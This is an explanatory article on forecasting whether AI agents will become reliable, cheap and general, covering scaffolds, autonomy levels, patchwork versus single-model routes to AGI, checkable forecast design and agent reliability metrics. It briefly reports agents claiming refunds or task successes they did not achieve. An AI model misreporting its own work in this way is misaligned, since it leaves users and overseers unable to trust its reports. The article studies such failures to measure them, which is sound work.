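# Will AI agents become reliable, cheap and general? How to forecast it and judge the evidence

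## What a narrow, supervised agent is and what is claimed about its future

An AI agent is a language model (a program trained to continue text) that runs in a loop. The model chooses an action, the surrounding software carries it out and returns the result as text, and the model chooses again until the task ends. Companies use agents to answer customers, fix code and search documents. Many of these agents do one kind of job in a few steps, and a person checks their work.

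Forecasts about narrow, supervised agents tend to predict that they will make fewer mistakes and cost less per task, and that developers will settle on common ways of testing them and connecting them to other software. They also tend to predict that today's small agents will then become components of far more general systems. To judge such a forecast, a reader needs to learn some terms and then examine each of its claims separately.

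### One refund, step by step

*Building effective agents*, a guide from the AI developer Anthropic, distinguishes agents, in which a language model directs the process and picks tools as it goes, from workflows, in which programmers fix the model's path in advance. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* makes much the same distinction and lists an agent's components as a model, tools and instructions.

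Suppose a customer of an online shop writes that a kettle leaks and asks for a refund. The message first goes to the scaffold, the program around the model that supplies tools, memory and instructions and runs the loop. The scaffold combines the shop's policy, a description of every available tool and the customer's message into one long text for the model. In the retail part of τ²-bench, a set of test tasks for customer-service agents, the policy is 1,158 words long and the list of tools has 15 entries, according to *Co-Evolving Acting and Forecasting for Language Agents* (2026). Developers measure and bill model use in tokens, units of about three quarters of an English word, so the policy alone is roughly 1,500 tokens.

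The model answers with a tool call, a short piece of structured text that names a tool and fills in its inputs. Here the call looks up the order. The model cannot reach the shop's database itself, so the scaffold reads the call, runs the query and adds the result to the text the model reads. One such round is called a step. The model then compares the facts with the policy. Under the τ²-bench retail rules, the agent can return or exchange items from a delivered order only once, and it must first explain the details and get an explicit yes from the customer. So the model writes to the customer and, after the customer says yes, makes the call that starts the refund. Finally, it tells the customer what to expect.

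In one task from *τ-bench* (2024), the predecessor of τ²-bench, the agent succeeds if it makes exactly one change to the database (a return, with an order number, an item number and a payment method) and includes two particular figures in its messages to the customer. The rest of the conversation can vary widely. An agent can pass this check and still break the rules, for instance by issuing the return before the customer confirms it.

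An agent can also fail in the opposite way, by reporting a refund that it never issued. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* therefore distinguishes the record of a run from its outcome, which is the state of the database at the end. Early mistakes can also affect the outcome. If the agent looks up the wrong order at the start, the shop can refund the wrong purchase even if the agent does every later step correctly.

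The test harness is a program, separate from the agent, that gives the agent its test tasks, runs it and scores the result. Anthropic calls this the "evaluation harness" and calls the scaffold the "agent harness", which can be confusing. Because the scaffold is part of the agent, a test score reflects both the model and the scaffold, and the same model may do better or worse in another scaffold.

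A shop can have the scaffold halt at any tool call until an employee approves it. OpenAI recommends rating each tool as low, medium or high risk, based on whether it can change data, whether its actions are reversible, what permissions it needs and how much money is at stake. A high rating can then trigger a pause, so the order lookup would run immediately but the refund might wait for approval. Asking the customer to confirm is a much weaker safeguard than asking an employee, because the customer would correct a mistake about which kettle to return but is unlikely to object to a refund that the shop shouldn't pay.

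### Breadth and supervision are separate scales

The refund agent is narrow because its developers built and tested it for one kind of task in one setting. A general agent handles many kinds of task without anyone rebuilding it for each. The refund agent is also supervised if a person approves its steps, checks its results or can interrupt it. How general an agent is and how closely it is supervised can change independently.

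Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, argue that autonomy is a design decision developers can make separately from capability. They grade autonomy by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. In their example, a user wants to understand the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. The model, tools and request stay the same, and only the user's role changes. A user acting as operator plans the research and asks the agent for search terms or summaries. A collaborator edits the agent's plan and keeps some of the tasks. A consultant leaves the planning and the work to the agent and comments along the way.

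Feng and colleagues also describe an agent whose only tool is a calculator and which processes large volumes of sums in the background with nobody watching. An agent with many tools may keep stopping to ask for feedback. They call the difference in tools a difference in "agency", which is close to breadth but not quite the same, because an agent could have fifty tools and use them all for refunds.

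In practice, breadth and independence may well rise together. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of definitions and measures, the autonomy levels that Morris and colleagues proposed in 2023 correlate with their levels of generality. A forecaster still cannot infer one from the other, because a shop can drop the approval step without broadening its agent's duties, or add invoices and deliveries to those duties while an employee still approves everything.

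Developers use the term "building block" loosely. Anthropic, for example, applies it to any language model with search, tools and memory attached. In the forecast about general systems, the term must mean an agent dependable enough for a larger system to use without a person checking each result. An agent can run unattended without meeting this standard. A shop may stop checking its agent's refunds simply because checking costs more than the occasional wrong refund. That can be sensible for the shop, but the errors will carry over into any larger system that relies on those refunds.

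### Four claims in one forecast

Applied to the refund agent, the usual forecast contains four claims:

- Reliability: the agent treats the same request correctly every time, including when the customer words it oddly.
- Cost: the shop pays less for each refund it accepts as correct, counting failed runs and the employee's time.
- Standardisation: connecting the agent to a different order system takes little custom programming, and test scores from two suppliers are comparable.
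- Combination: the refund agent becomes one part of a much more general system.

Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) combine several of these claims in *Distributional AGI Safety*, a Google DeepMind paper. They offer the following argument as a hypothesis that deserves serious consideration. The most capable models are too expensive for most tasks, so businesses choose cheaper specialised agents. Common protocols then let those agents find and call one another, and general capability emerges from the resulting network. The paper's examples of such protocols are the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open specification for connecting models to outside tools and data, and Agent2Agent, a protocol for communication between agents. The argument depends on more than the first three claims on the list.

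Suppose all three hold, and the shop now has nearly faultless agents for refunds, deliveries and invoices, all cheap and all on the same connectors. Then a supplier goes bankrupt with four hundred orders outstanding. Something has to work out what the job consists of, give each agent its part, notice that no agent covers insolvency claims, and reconcile conflicting answers. Improving the refund agent does not provide any of this, and a standard connector can carry a request but cannot work out what to request.

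A system of several agents can also be less reliable than each agent in it. If a job passes through five agents in sequence, each correct 95% of the time, and their errors are independent and nobody catches them, the job comes out right about 77% of the time (0.95⁵). Checks between the agents can raise that figure, but they add to the cost of the job.

Coordination may also be a separate ability that does not improve in step with skill at individual tasks. *Organizing Intelligence* (2026) models the two separately, which allows for an AI that exceeds every human at individual tasks but whose copies coordinate too poorly to gain increasing returns from working together. The paper relays a report from OpenAI researchers that agents trained together readily end up working independently instead of dividing the labour. It also cites an estimate by Brown that coordination among agents accounts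 for less than 10% of recent breakthroughs at the frontier. This is one person's estimate, not a measurement, but it conflicts with the expectation of Tomašev and colleagues that copies of one model should coordinate more easily than people do, because they can exchange information very fast and are less likely to be at odds. Any forecast about combining agents has to take a position on how well they will coordinate.

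Another reason to keep the combination claim separate is that reliability, low cost and standard connectors would help a single general agent just as much, and such an agent might handle the refunds itself.

### Two routes to a general system

On the combination route, the collection of AI systems as a whole is general, but no single system has to be. Drexler (2019) gave an early full statement of this idea, which he called comprehensive AI services, in *Reframing Superintelligence*, a technical report for the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford. Drexler starts by observing that AI mostly reaches people as services, such as translation or image recognition, and that many services are parts of others. Specialised services can combine into more complex ones, and some services only coordinate others. AI research and development also consists of tasks, which AI can take over bit by bit. The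 collection then includes the service of developing new services, so the range of tasks it covers can keep growing.

Drexler pictures all tasks as a space in which similar tasks lie close together. Each service covers a patch of the space, like a tile, and a broader service is a larger tile. A request can be routed by representing it and the services as lists of numbers and picking the service whose numbers are nearest. Alibaba already recommended products this way, at a scale of billions of items and customers. A request that falls into a gap between tiles goes to a slower, more expensive service that can train a new one to fill the gap. Broader research systems handle the gaps that this service cannot fill. Much of Drexler's argument depends on this ability to add services, because he equates comprehensive services with general intelligence on the grounds that the collection can extend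 itself indefinitely. A fixed set of narrow agents, however large, would not meet that description.

Drexler's main reason for expecting AI to take this shape is the division of labour. Organic chemistry and customer relations share little knowledge, so a company gains little by merging the two jobs, and a single opaque system that did both would have to reproduce the division internally. An early reader, in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), thought the ideas important but doubted many of the conclusions. Drexler also found it difficult to imagine what generalisation by a single system across the full range of human knowledge could mean. That premise has held up poorly, since one language model now translates, writes code and answers medical questions, but the cost argument for specialisation does not depend on it.

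Tomašev and colleagues call their version of the route "patchwork AGI". They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system that can perform any task humans can routinely perform. They illustrate the patchwork with a financial report: one agent finds the news and company filings, another extracts the figures, a third runs the analysis in code, and an orchestrating agent assigns the work and writes the summary. The example explains the mechanism but doesn't prove much, since one capable agent with the same tools might write the report alone. They propose a more demanding sign that a patchwork AGI has arrived, which is that the network routinely solves tasks none of its members can solve alone, across a wide enough range of fields.

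On the other route, one general model takes over the work of the narrow agents. This can happen gradually, because the model inside a narrow agent is often general already, and only its instructions, its tools and the tests its developers ran make the agent narrow. OpenAI advises developers to get as much as they can out of a single agent before adding others, and to reuse one flexible set of instructions with the policy details swapped in. A shop that follows this advice might give its refund agent the delivery tools next month and the invoices after that, and end up with one agent instead of three. However, OpenAI reports that some agents manage more than 15 distinct tools while others struggle with fewer than 10 that overlap. Tomašev and colleagues also object that even if the most capable models became much cheaper, specialised ones might still be slightly cheaper.

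The routes can also mix. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes groups of already general agents, such as fully automated companies, whose abilities far exceed those of any member. On a smaller scale, OpenAI lists a "Refund agent" among the tools that a managing agent might call. The two agents may be the same general model with different instructions, even though the arrangement looks like combination. The number of agents in a system is therefore weak evidence of which route produced its abilities. A better test is to give one general agent the same tools and budget as the group and see which tasks only the group can finish.

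## Turning the claims into forecasts that can be checked

Suppose one person predicts that "agents will be reliable by 2028" and another disagrees. When 2028 arrives, both can claim they were right, because they never agreed on what "reliable" meant. To settle the question, they have to agree in advance on what to measure, what score is high enough, the date, the set of tasks, how much help people may give the agent, and who decides.

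### A finished question about refunds

For the refund agent, the choices might be these:

- The measure is the share of refund requests that the agent resolves correctly. The shop's records have to be right at the end, and the agent has to follow the shop's rules on the way.
- The threshold is 99%.
- The date is 31 December 2028. "By 2028" could also mean before the year starts, and agents can change a lot in twelve months.
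- The tasks are 2,000 requests, a random sample of everything customers send to five online shops during 2028. A supplier who chose the requests could leave out the awkward ones.
- No employee may help. The refund agent has to work at the highest of the four autonomy levels that Gartner (2026), a research and advisory company, distinguishes, where people review exceptions and overall results but not individual decisions. A request counts as a failure if an employee takes it over.
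- An auditor with no financial tie to the shops or the supplier decides.

Put together, the question becomes:

> During 2028, will any single agent on the market correctly resolve at least 99% of 2,000 refund requests without an employee approving, correcting or taking over any of them? The requests must be a random sample from five online shops, and an auditor with no financial tie to the shops or the supplier must judge the results. If nobody publishes such an audit by 30 June 2029, the question is void.

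Without the final sentence, a pessimist could treat the lack of an audit as a no, although it may only mean that nobody paid for one. Because of the words "any single agent", a yes would mean only that one supplier had managed it, which is a much weaker result than most suppliers managing it.

The sample also has to be large. An agent that is right 97% of the time has about a one in five chance of scoring 99% or better on 100 requests by luck. On 2,000 requests, it has practically no chance of doing so.

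### How the threshold and the setting change the answer

A hypothetical agent correctly resolves 99.5% of the requests in a test suite, a fixed set of tasks with simulated customers. In a real shop, 90% of requests resemble those in the test suite. The other 10% are unusual. For example, the customer paid with two gift cards, or the courier left the parcel with a neighbour who has since moved away. The agent gets 80% of the unusual requests right, so it correctly resolves about 97.6% of all live requests (0.9 × 99.5% + 0.1 × 80%).

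| Setting | Correct | Passes at 50%? | Passes at 99%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test suite | 99.5% | Yes | Yes |
| Real shop, agent handles everything | 97.6% | Yes | No |
| Real shop, employees take the unusual requests | 99.5% of the rest | Yes | Yes |

The agent is the same in every row. It passes in the bottom row only because employees do the hardest tenth of the work, and only if it can identify unusual requests.

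Going from 50% to 99% reliability requires a fiftyfold cut in errors, from 500 in every 1,000 requests to 10. If an agent starts at 50% in 2026 and its error rate halves every year, it reaches 99% in about 2032. Two forecasters who expect the same progress could therefore disagree about whether agents are reliable already or won't be until the 2030s, because one sets the bar at 50% and the other at 99%.

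The right threshold depends on how much harm an error does. A programmer who can quickly test an agent's code and throw away the failures may be happy with a 50% success rate, but a shop that pays out money on every request needs a higher one.

### Gartner's forecasts lack a way to count

In June 2025, Gartner (2025) predicted that companies would cancel more than 40% of "agentic AI" projects (those built around agents) by the end of 2027 because of rising costs, unclear business value and inadequate risk controls. Its analyst Anushree Verma argued that most projects were early experiments driven by hype, and that the models of the time could not pursue complex business goals on their own. Gartner also polled 3,412 webinar attendees, of whom 19% said their organisation had invested significantly in agents and 42% said it had invested conservatively. The poll gives an idea of how many organisations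 were investing but does not measure how many projects fail, so the 40% is best read as an analyst's judgement.

This forecast would be difficult to settle even in 2028. Nobody keeps a register of agent projects, and Gartner's announcement has no rule for whether a pilot that ends on schedule, or a project merged into another, counts as a cancellation. It also doesn't compare agent projects with other software projects. If companies normally cancel 40% of their experimental software projects, the forecast would be correct without showing anything specific about agents.

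The forecast remains open, and Gartner does not appear to have revised it. *Quatro em cada dez projetos de IA autônoma devem ser cancelados* (2026), an article in the Brazilian business magazine Exame, repeated the original figure in October 2026. In ITPro's *The AI rollback nobody wants to talk about* (2026), Verma said that interest in moving agents into regular use was accelerating, but that companies would struggle to sustain deployments without tangible value.

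According to IT-Online's *‘Volume is not value’ when it comes to AI* (2026), Gartner put the chance that an AI use case succeeds at one in five. In a more recent Gartner survey of 2,002 technology executives, described in the same article, only 31% had guidelines for when a pilot should not go into production, and only 17% had guidelines for abandoning low-value AI already in use. The survey covers all kinds of AI, not just agents. But if companies rarely stop projects that don't work, the share they cancel could stay below 40% while the share that disappoints is far higher. A low cancellation rate would then be poor evidence that agents had succeeded.

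Gartner's forecasts about business software have a different problem. In June 2025, it predicted that 33% of business applications would include agentic AI by 2028, up from less than 1% in 2024, and that agents would make at least 15% of day-to-day work decisions by then. In August, Gartner (2025) predicted that 40% of business applications would include agents for specific tasks by the end of 2026, up from less than 5%. If both forecasts count the same thing, Gartner raised the share and brought the date forward by more than a year, but it did not present the new figure as a revision. The August announcement also opens with 40% but later changes this to "up to 40%", which would be true even if the share rose only to 6%.

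The August forecast runs to the end of 2026, so someone should soon be able to check it. In late October, however, Exame's *IA agêntica* (2026) still described the figure as a projection, not a description of systems already in use. Checking it would require a list of business applications and a rule for deciding which of their features are agents.

In May 2026 Gartner predicted that 40% of enterprises will demote or shut down autonomous agents by 2027 because of governance gaps they discover only after something goes wrong in live use. This prediction is easy to confuse with the one about cancelled projects, but it counts companies rather than projects. A company that runs a thousand agents and demotes one would count, so the forecast could come true even if businesses keep nearly all their agents.

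### Karpathy's decade depends on what an agent is

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI and former head of AI at Tesla, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in October 2025 that people should expect a decade of agents rather than a year of agents. He said agents lacked intelligence, were poor at using a computer and could not remember what people told them. He thought fixing these problems would take about ten years.

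In *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) noticed that Karpathy was using a demanding definition of an agent, something like an employee or intern whom a company would hire. Willison prefers a different definition, and only the day before he had accepted 2025 as the year of agents. The two could have disagreed about the forecast even if they agreed on every fact about the software.

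Karpathy's view of coding agents then changed within months. He concluded that they had crossed "some kind of threshold of coherence" in December 2025 (The Decoder, *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes mostly in English*). He told an interviewer in March 2026 that he had gone from writing 80% of his code himself to delegating 80% of it to an agent (Fortune, 2026). But he still thought agents needed direction, judgement and oversight from people (The Decoder, *Andrej Karpathy says programming is unrecognizable now that AI agents actually work*). In October 2026 he wrote that most professionals still saw only a modest benefit from AI, while a small minority saw progress "going vertical" (Business Today, *Only 5,000 people have access to AI agents*).

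His forecast, as he defined it, runs until about 2035, so nobody can score it yet. An agent that needs a programmer's constant direction does not match the employee he described. But his reasons for expecting slow progress look weaker than they did, at least for code. In October 2025, the "decade of agents" would have suggested that he would not delegate most of his coding within a year, but he did. He is also just one exceptionally skilled programmer, so his experience is little help in predicting when a shop can let an agent handle its refunds.

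Survey results are ambiguous in the same way. When Gartner (2025) questioned 360 managers of business software in May and June 2025, 75% were piloting, deploying or already using some form of AI agent, but only 15% were considering fully autonomous ones. A journalist could report either number as the share of companies turning to agents. Sellers also rename old chatbots as agents, which Gartner calls "agent washing". In June 2025 it estimated that only about 130 of the thousands of companies claiming to sell agents had genuine ones.

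Categories can also change between forecasts. In its 2026 forecast of AI spending, Gartner began counting agents and assistants separately from other AI software and added consumer agents and assistants, according to TechCentral.ie's *Gartner expects global AI spending to grow by 49.5% in 2026*. If someone compares this forecast with an older one without matching the categories first, some of the apparent growth in agents may come from the new categories.

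### A panel with a clear question and a fast answer

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters, who are people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, it asked them to forecast the longest 80% time horizon that any AI model would reach by the end of 2026. This horizon, which the research organisation METR measures, is the length of software task that a model completes with an 80% success rate, where length is the time a skilled person needs. The question has a measure, a threshold, a date, a set of tasks and an outside organisation whose results can settle it.

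In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert predicted a best horizon of 3.4 hours, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3. The best horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. On 8 May, with the survey still open and more than seven months left in the forecast period, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. That was already above the public's median and only 18 minutes below the experts'. The final answer can't be lower than this unless METR revises the result downwards, so the experts' median now looks more likely to be too low than too high.

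In the same survey, the median expert expected an increase from 1.5 to 3.4 hours, about 1.2 doublings, within just over eight months. Reaching 8 hours takes about 1.2 more doublings, yet the median expert gave even odds of that happening by 2030. Together, these answers imply that progress will slow sharply after 2026. Some experts may expect that, and others may have answered the long-range question more cautiously. Each median also comes from a separate question, so the two numbers need not describe any one expert's view. Superforecasters expected 8 hours in 2028.

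The panel also forecast artificial general intelligence. The institute's definition requires a system on the market that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must do so on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each job, at no more than five times the cost of human labour, and more than half of the panel must agree that it exists. The definition is unusually precise, but the panel's opinion decides whether it has been met, and panellists could disagree about a given system.

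The median expert gave an 80% chance that this would happen before 2100 and, if it did, expected it in 2050. The 2050 date applies only to the 80% of cases in which it happens, so the chance by 2050 is roughly 40% (0.8 × 0.5), not the 50% a reader might assume. Checking the exact question behind a headline helps avoid this mistake. Good Judgment, a company that works with superforecasters, made a similar complaint about one of the panel's earlier surveys. Its *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) argues that the full report gives a very different account from the institute's blog post.

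### The AI Futures Project marks its own work

The AI Futures Project is a small forecasting group that published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI progress accelerates dramatically within a few years, in April 2025. In early 2026 the group compared the scenario's predictions for 2025 with what had happened. It estimated that measurable progress had run at roughly 65% of the scenario's pace, and that most of the predictions without numbers were on track. At that pace, a development that the scenario places two years away would take about three. The group was grading its own forecasts and may have been generous, but few forecasters publish any grade, and this one was unfavorable to the group's best-known work.

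The group now forecasts when an "Automated Coder" will arrive, meaning the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date from late 2029 to mid-2028, and his colleague Eli Lifland moved his by a similar amount. The AI Futures Project brought its dates forward slightly again in August 2026 and reported somewhat more confidence in them. The forecast is based on a model that originally used METR's time horizons to estimate how much computing power, adjusted for better algorithms, an Automated Coder would require.

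Kokotajlo's date moved by well over a year in about three months. Forecasters should revise their dates when the evidence changes, but a shift that large suggests that nobody should plan around a particular quarter of 2028. The milestone is also hard to observe, because no company will ever have to choose between all its engineers and all its AI. Someone would have to infer the answer from hiring, spending or interviews with managers. Even if an Automated Coder arrives on time, it writes software, so it could still be unclear whether agents can run the rest of a business.

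### Forecasts from companies that sell agents

OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. When its chief executive Sam Altman announced this in October 2025, he called it an internal goal and warned that the company might fail completely. A company may set an ambitious goal to motivate its staff or impress investors, so a goal is not quite a forecast. This one has a clear date but no public test that an outsider could run, which would leave OpenAI to judge its own success. A better test would let outside researchers choose the problems and assess the results without knowing whether a person or a machine had produced them. The date is still more than a year away, so there is time to agree on such a test.

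IBM, which sells agents to businesses, published a study in which 75% of executives expected agents to be operating independently by the end of 2026, according to Exame. The figure measures what potential customers expect and would be the same whether or not the agents worked. Gartner has a milder conflict of interest, because it sells advice rather than agents. In August 2025 it warned software executives that they had three to six months to settle on a strategy for agents or risk falling behind, and it directed clients to its reports. It also directed clients to its reports in its pessimistic June announcement.

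The forecasts could still be right, and they are informative because OpenAI can see unreleased models that outsiders cannot. But a seller's forecast deserves much more weight once the seller has agreed to let someone else check it.

### Capability and adoption can move at different speeds

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* that AI will take decades to transform the economy, even if AI methods improve quickly. Developers first have to turn a method into useful products. People and organisations then have to adopt the products and rearrange their work around them, which they can do only as fast as people can change, and more slowly where mistakes are dangerous. Their main historical comparison is electricity. Factories gained little from replacing a steam engine with an electric motor until owners redesigned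 the buildings and the work inside them, which took about forty years.

So far, the evidence from large companies fits this account fairly well. McKinsey found that 40% of companies with revenue above a billion dollars were scaling up agents in 2026, up from 27% a year earlier, as Exame reported. Yet the share of executives who attributed any effect on operating profit to AI stayed at 37%. Gartner (2026) also forecasts a gap between adoption and benefit. It expects AI agents to outnumber salespeople by ten to one by 2028, but fewer than 40% of salespeople to say that agents have made them more productive.

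Programming is the awkward case for Narayanan and Kapoor, since Karpathy reorganised his own work within weeks. They could reply that code is unusually easy to test and undo, so programmers can safely delegate it long before a hospital or a bank could delegate its decisions. An opponent would reply that programming is just the first profession to change. "Decades" is too vague to decide between them soon, but it could help to ask whether, by the end of 2028, agents will issue most refunds at large online shops without an employee approving each one. Refunds are almost as easy to reverse as code, but they involve customers, money and company policy. If capable agents are on sale and shops still have employees approve most refunds, that would support Narayanan and Kapoor.

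## Measuring how reliably an agent works

An agent that gets 80% of refund requests right may fail on the same kinds of request every time, or it may fail at random. Its accuracy is the same either way, but a shop would have to manage the two cases very differently. Reliability measures help to tell them apart. They also cover how well an agent handles odd wording and faulty tools, whether its confidence is lower when it is wrong, and how much damage its mistakes do.

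### Two agents with the same accuracy

Suppose a shop tests two agents on ten refund requests, running each request many times. Agent A always gets the same eight right and the other two wrong. Agent B gets each of the ten right 80% of the time.

| Measure | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| pass^5 (all five runs succeed) | 0.80 | 0.33 |
| pass@5 (at least one of five succeeds) | 0.80 | 0.9997 |
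| Outcome consistency | 1 | 0.36 |

To calculate outcome consistency, a tester finds the share of runs that succeed on each task, p, and averages (2p − 1)² over all tasks. A task scores 1 if every run ends the same way and 0 if half the runs succeed. Each of B's tasks scores (2 × 0.8 − 1)², or 0.36. The two tasks that A always gets wrong each score 1, so an agent that failed every task on every run would also score 1 overall.

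A shop can use agent A unattended if it can recognise the two kinds of refund request that A gets wrong and send them to an employee, because A handles the rest without error. The shop can't sort requests this way for agent B, which has a one in five chance of getting any request wrong and whose errors can't be predicted from the request. If the shop can't recognise the requests that A gets wrong, A has no advantage, because both agents get a fifth of all refunds wrong.

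B is the better choice when answers are easy to check, as with code that has a good automatic test. With enough retries, B solves all ten tasks, while A never solves more than eight. A shop could also run B five times before changing the database and use the majority answer. If B's errors are independent, the majority is right 94% of the time, at about five times the cost. Running A five times produces the same two wrong answers each time.

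Testers usually estimate pass^k from a fixed number of runs. If c of n runs succeed, the estimate for that task is the share of possible sets of k runs that contain only successes, C(c, k) / C(n, k). With four successes in five runs, pass^2 is 6/10. *BC-Bench* (2026), a test of agents on business software, reports pass^5 but not pass@k, on the grounds that engineers care whether an agent works when asked, not whether one of many retries succeeds.

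Real agents fall between A and B. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) cites the original τ-bench study, in which GPT-4o solved 61% of retail tasks on a single run but only 25% on all eight runs. If it had had the same 61% chance of solving every task, it would have solved only about 2% on all eight runs (0.61⁸). GPT-4o must therefore have been dependable on some tasks and erratic on others.

An average can also hide inconsistent results on individual tasks. In *ComponentBench* (2026), one agent based on GPT-5 mini passed 52.5% of 278 tasks in each of two runs, but 17.3% of the tasks changed result between the runs, with as many going from pass to fail as from fail to pass.

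### Twelve measures of reliability

A Princeton University team that includes Narayanan and Kapoor designed a broader procedure. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) divides reliability into four dimensions that recur in aviation, nuclear power and other fields where failures can kill people. It then defines twelve metrics, each scored from 0 to 1, where higher is better.

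| Dimension | Metric | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Whether repeated runs of a task end the same way |
| Consistency | Action mix | Whether runs use the same kinds of action in similar proportions |
| Consistency | Action order | Whether runs take those actions in the same order |
| Consistency | Resources | How steady cost, time and number of calls are |
| Robustness | Faults | Accuracy when tools fail, divided by normal accuracy |
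| Robustness | Environment | Accuracy with altered data and tool formats, divided by normal accuracy |
| Robustness | Prompt | Accuracy with reworded instructions, divided by normal accuracy |
| Predictability | Calibration | Whether stated confidence matches the actual success rate |
| Predictability | Discrimination | Whether confidence is higher on successes than on failures |
| Predictability | Brier score | Calibration and discrimination combined |
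| Safety | Compliance | Share of tasks in which the agent breaks no rule |
| Safety | Harm severity | How mild the violations are when they happen |

To measure consistency, the team runs every task five times and, where the provider allows it, turns off the deliberate randomness in the model's choice of words. To measure prompt robustness, they have another model reword each instruction five times, imitating how people type. One rewording might read "population of capital of the country w/ eiffel tower?" To measure environment robustness, they change the format of what tools return, so a departure time of "14:00:00" becomes "2:00 PM" under a slightly different field name.

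The fault test makes each tool call go wrong with probability 0.2, most often through a timeout or a server error. But in the published pseudocode, the program that injects the fault also retries the call up to three times, with success probabilities of 30%, 50% and 70%, so the agent faces a lasting failure on only about 2% of calls (0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3).

After each task, the agent rates its confidence that it succeeded from 0 to 100. The team uses these ratings for three scores:

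- For calibration, they group tasks by stated confidence and find the gap between average confidence and actual accuracy in each group. The score is 1 − Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|, where n_b is the number of tasks in group b and N is the total. If an agent says 90% on every task and gets 60% right, it scores 0.7.
- For discrimination, they take every possible pair of one success and one failure, and count the share in which the agent was more confident about the success. Guessing gives 0.5.
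- The Brier score is 1 − the average of (c − y)², where c is the stated confidence between 0 and 1, and y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure.

The overall score is a plain average of three dimensions:

> Overall reliability = ⅓ (consistency + robustness + predictability)

Consistency is the average of outcome, action and resource consistency, so action mix and action order together make up one third of it. Robustness is the average of its three metrics, and predictability is the Brier score. The team leaves safety out of the total because an average could hide an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and does something catastrophic in the remaining 1%. They report it separately as 1 − (chance of a violation × average severity of violations), using GPT-4o to judge the records of the runs.

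The study's formula for outcome consistency has changed, so scores from different versions may not be comparable. According to Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, a website with the study's results, the first version overestimated the spread between runs by a factor of K/(K − 1), where K is the number of runs. As a result, any task without a unanimous result scored 0. The corrected formula gives 0.36 for four successes in five runs and 0.04 for two. With five runs, the corrected score is still a little too high for an agent like B, about 0.49 on average instead of 0.36, because some of its tasks will succeed every time by luck.

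### What improved and what did not

The Princeton team tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two very different sets of tasks. GAIA, a test for general assistants, has 165 questions that may require browsing the web, reading files and several steps of reasoning. The agent's short answer must match the correct one, and people typically get more than 90% right. In the airline part of τ-bench, simulated customers ask to book, change or cancel flights, and success depends on the final state of the database. The team used the 26 of its 50 tasks that an earlier check found free of errors.

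Calibration improved noticeably. Older models often claimed to have solved tasks they had failed, while recent ones, especially Anthropic's Claude models, estimate their success rates more accurately. Compliance improved too, with the newest models breaking far fewer rules. But wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation for all models, which is a problem for a shop that uses an agent to handle refunds.

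Rabanser and colleagues report that outcome consistency improved little and that discrimination on GAIA barely improved or got worse. Calibration without discrimination is not much use to a shop. An agent that reports 70% confidence after every refund and is right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but an employee still can't tell which refunds to check.

Agents also tended to take the same kinds of action from run to run, but in a different order. Small models were often at least as consistent as large ones. The team suggests that larger models vary more because they have more ways to solve a task.

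Reliability rose moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. One explanation is that the airline agent in τ-bench has a fixed set of tools and only a few valid ways to use them, so misreading a request can do limited damage. On the open web, where GAIA agents search, a slightly different reading can lead to a different search, and each later step builds on the mistake. Rewording the requests hurt several models much more on GAIA than on τ-bench, which fits this explanation.

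But structure did not make the agents better at judging their own work. On τ-bench every model was overconfident, and most models' ratings of their own work were no better than chance at distinguishing correct results from incorrect ones. Only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did modestly better. The comparison between the two benchmarks is also rough, because with only 26 tasks, an agent with a true accuracy of 80% could easily score eight points higher or lower by chance.

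### Most of the gain in the overall score comes from accuracy

The study's main finding is that two years of rapid progress in capability brought only small improvements in reliability. The tracker's table looks more encouraging at first, with overall scores ranging from 0.69 for the least reliable agent to 0.87 for the most reliable.

| Measure | Least reliable agent | Most reliable agent | Contribution to the gap |
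|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 16.7% | 74.6% | not part of the score |
| Consistency | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.03 |
| Robustness | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.01 |
| Predictability (Brier score) | 0.43 | 0.84 | 0.14 |
| Overall reliability | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.18 |

The bottom agent's reliability score was 0.31 short of perfect, so the top agent's score, which is 0.18 higher, closes 58% of that gap. The equivalent figure for accuracy is about 70%, so reliability is only slightly behind by this measure.

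Yet about three quarters of the rise comes from the Brier score, which can go up without an agent getting better at recognizing its own mistakes. An agent that claimed 90% confidence after every task would have a Brier score of 0.32 at 16.7% accuracy and 0.79 at 74.6% accuracy. That gain is bigger than the one in the table, and it comes entirely from solving more tasks. Across the 15 agents, the Brier score has a correlation of 0.93 with accuracy, where 1 would be a perfect straight line, while outcome consistency has a correlation of only 0.43 with accuracy.

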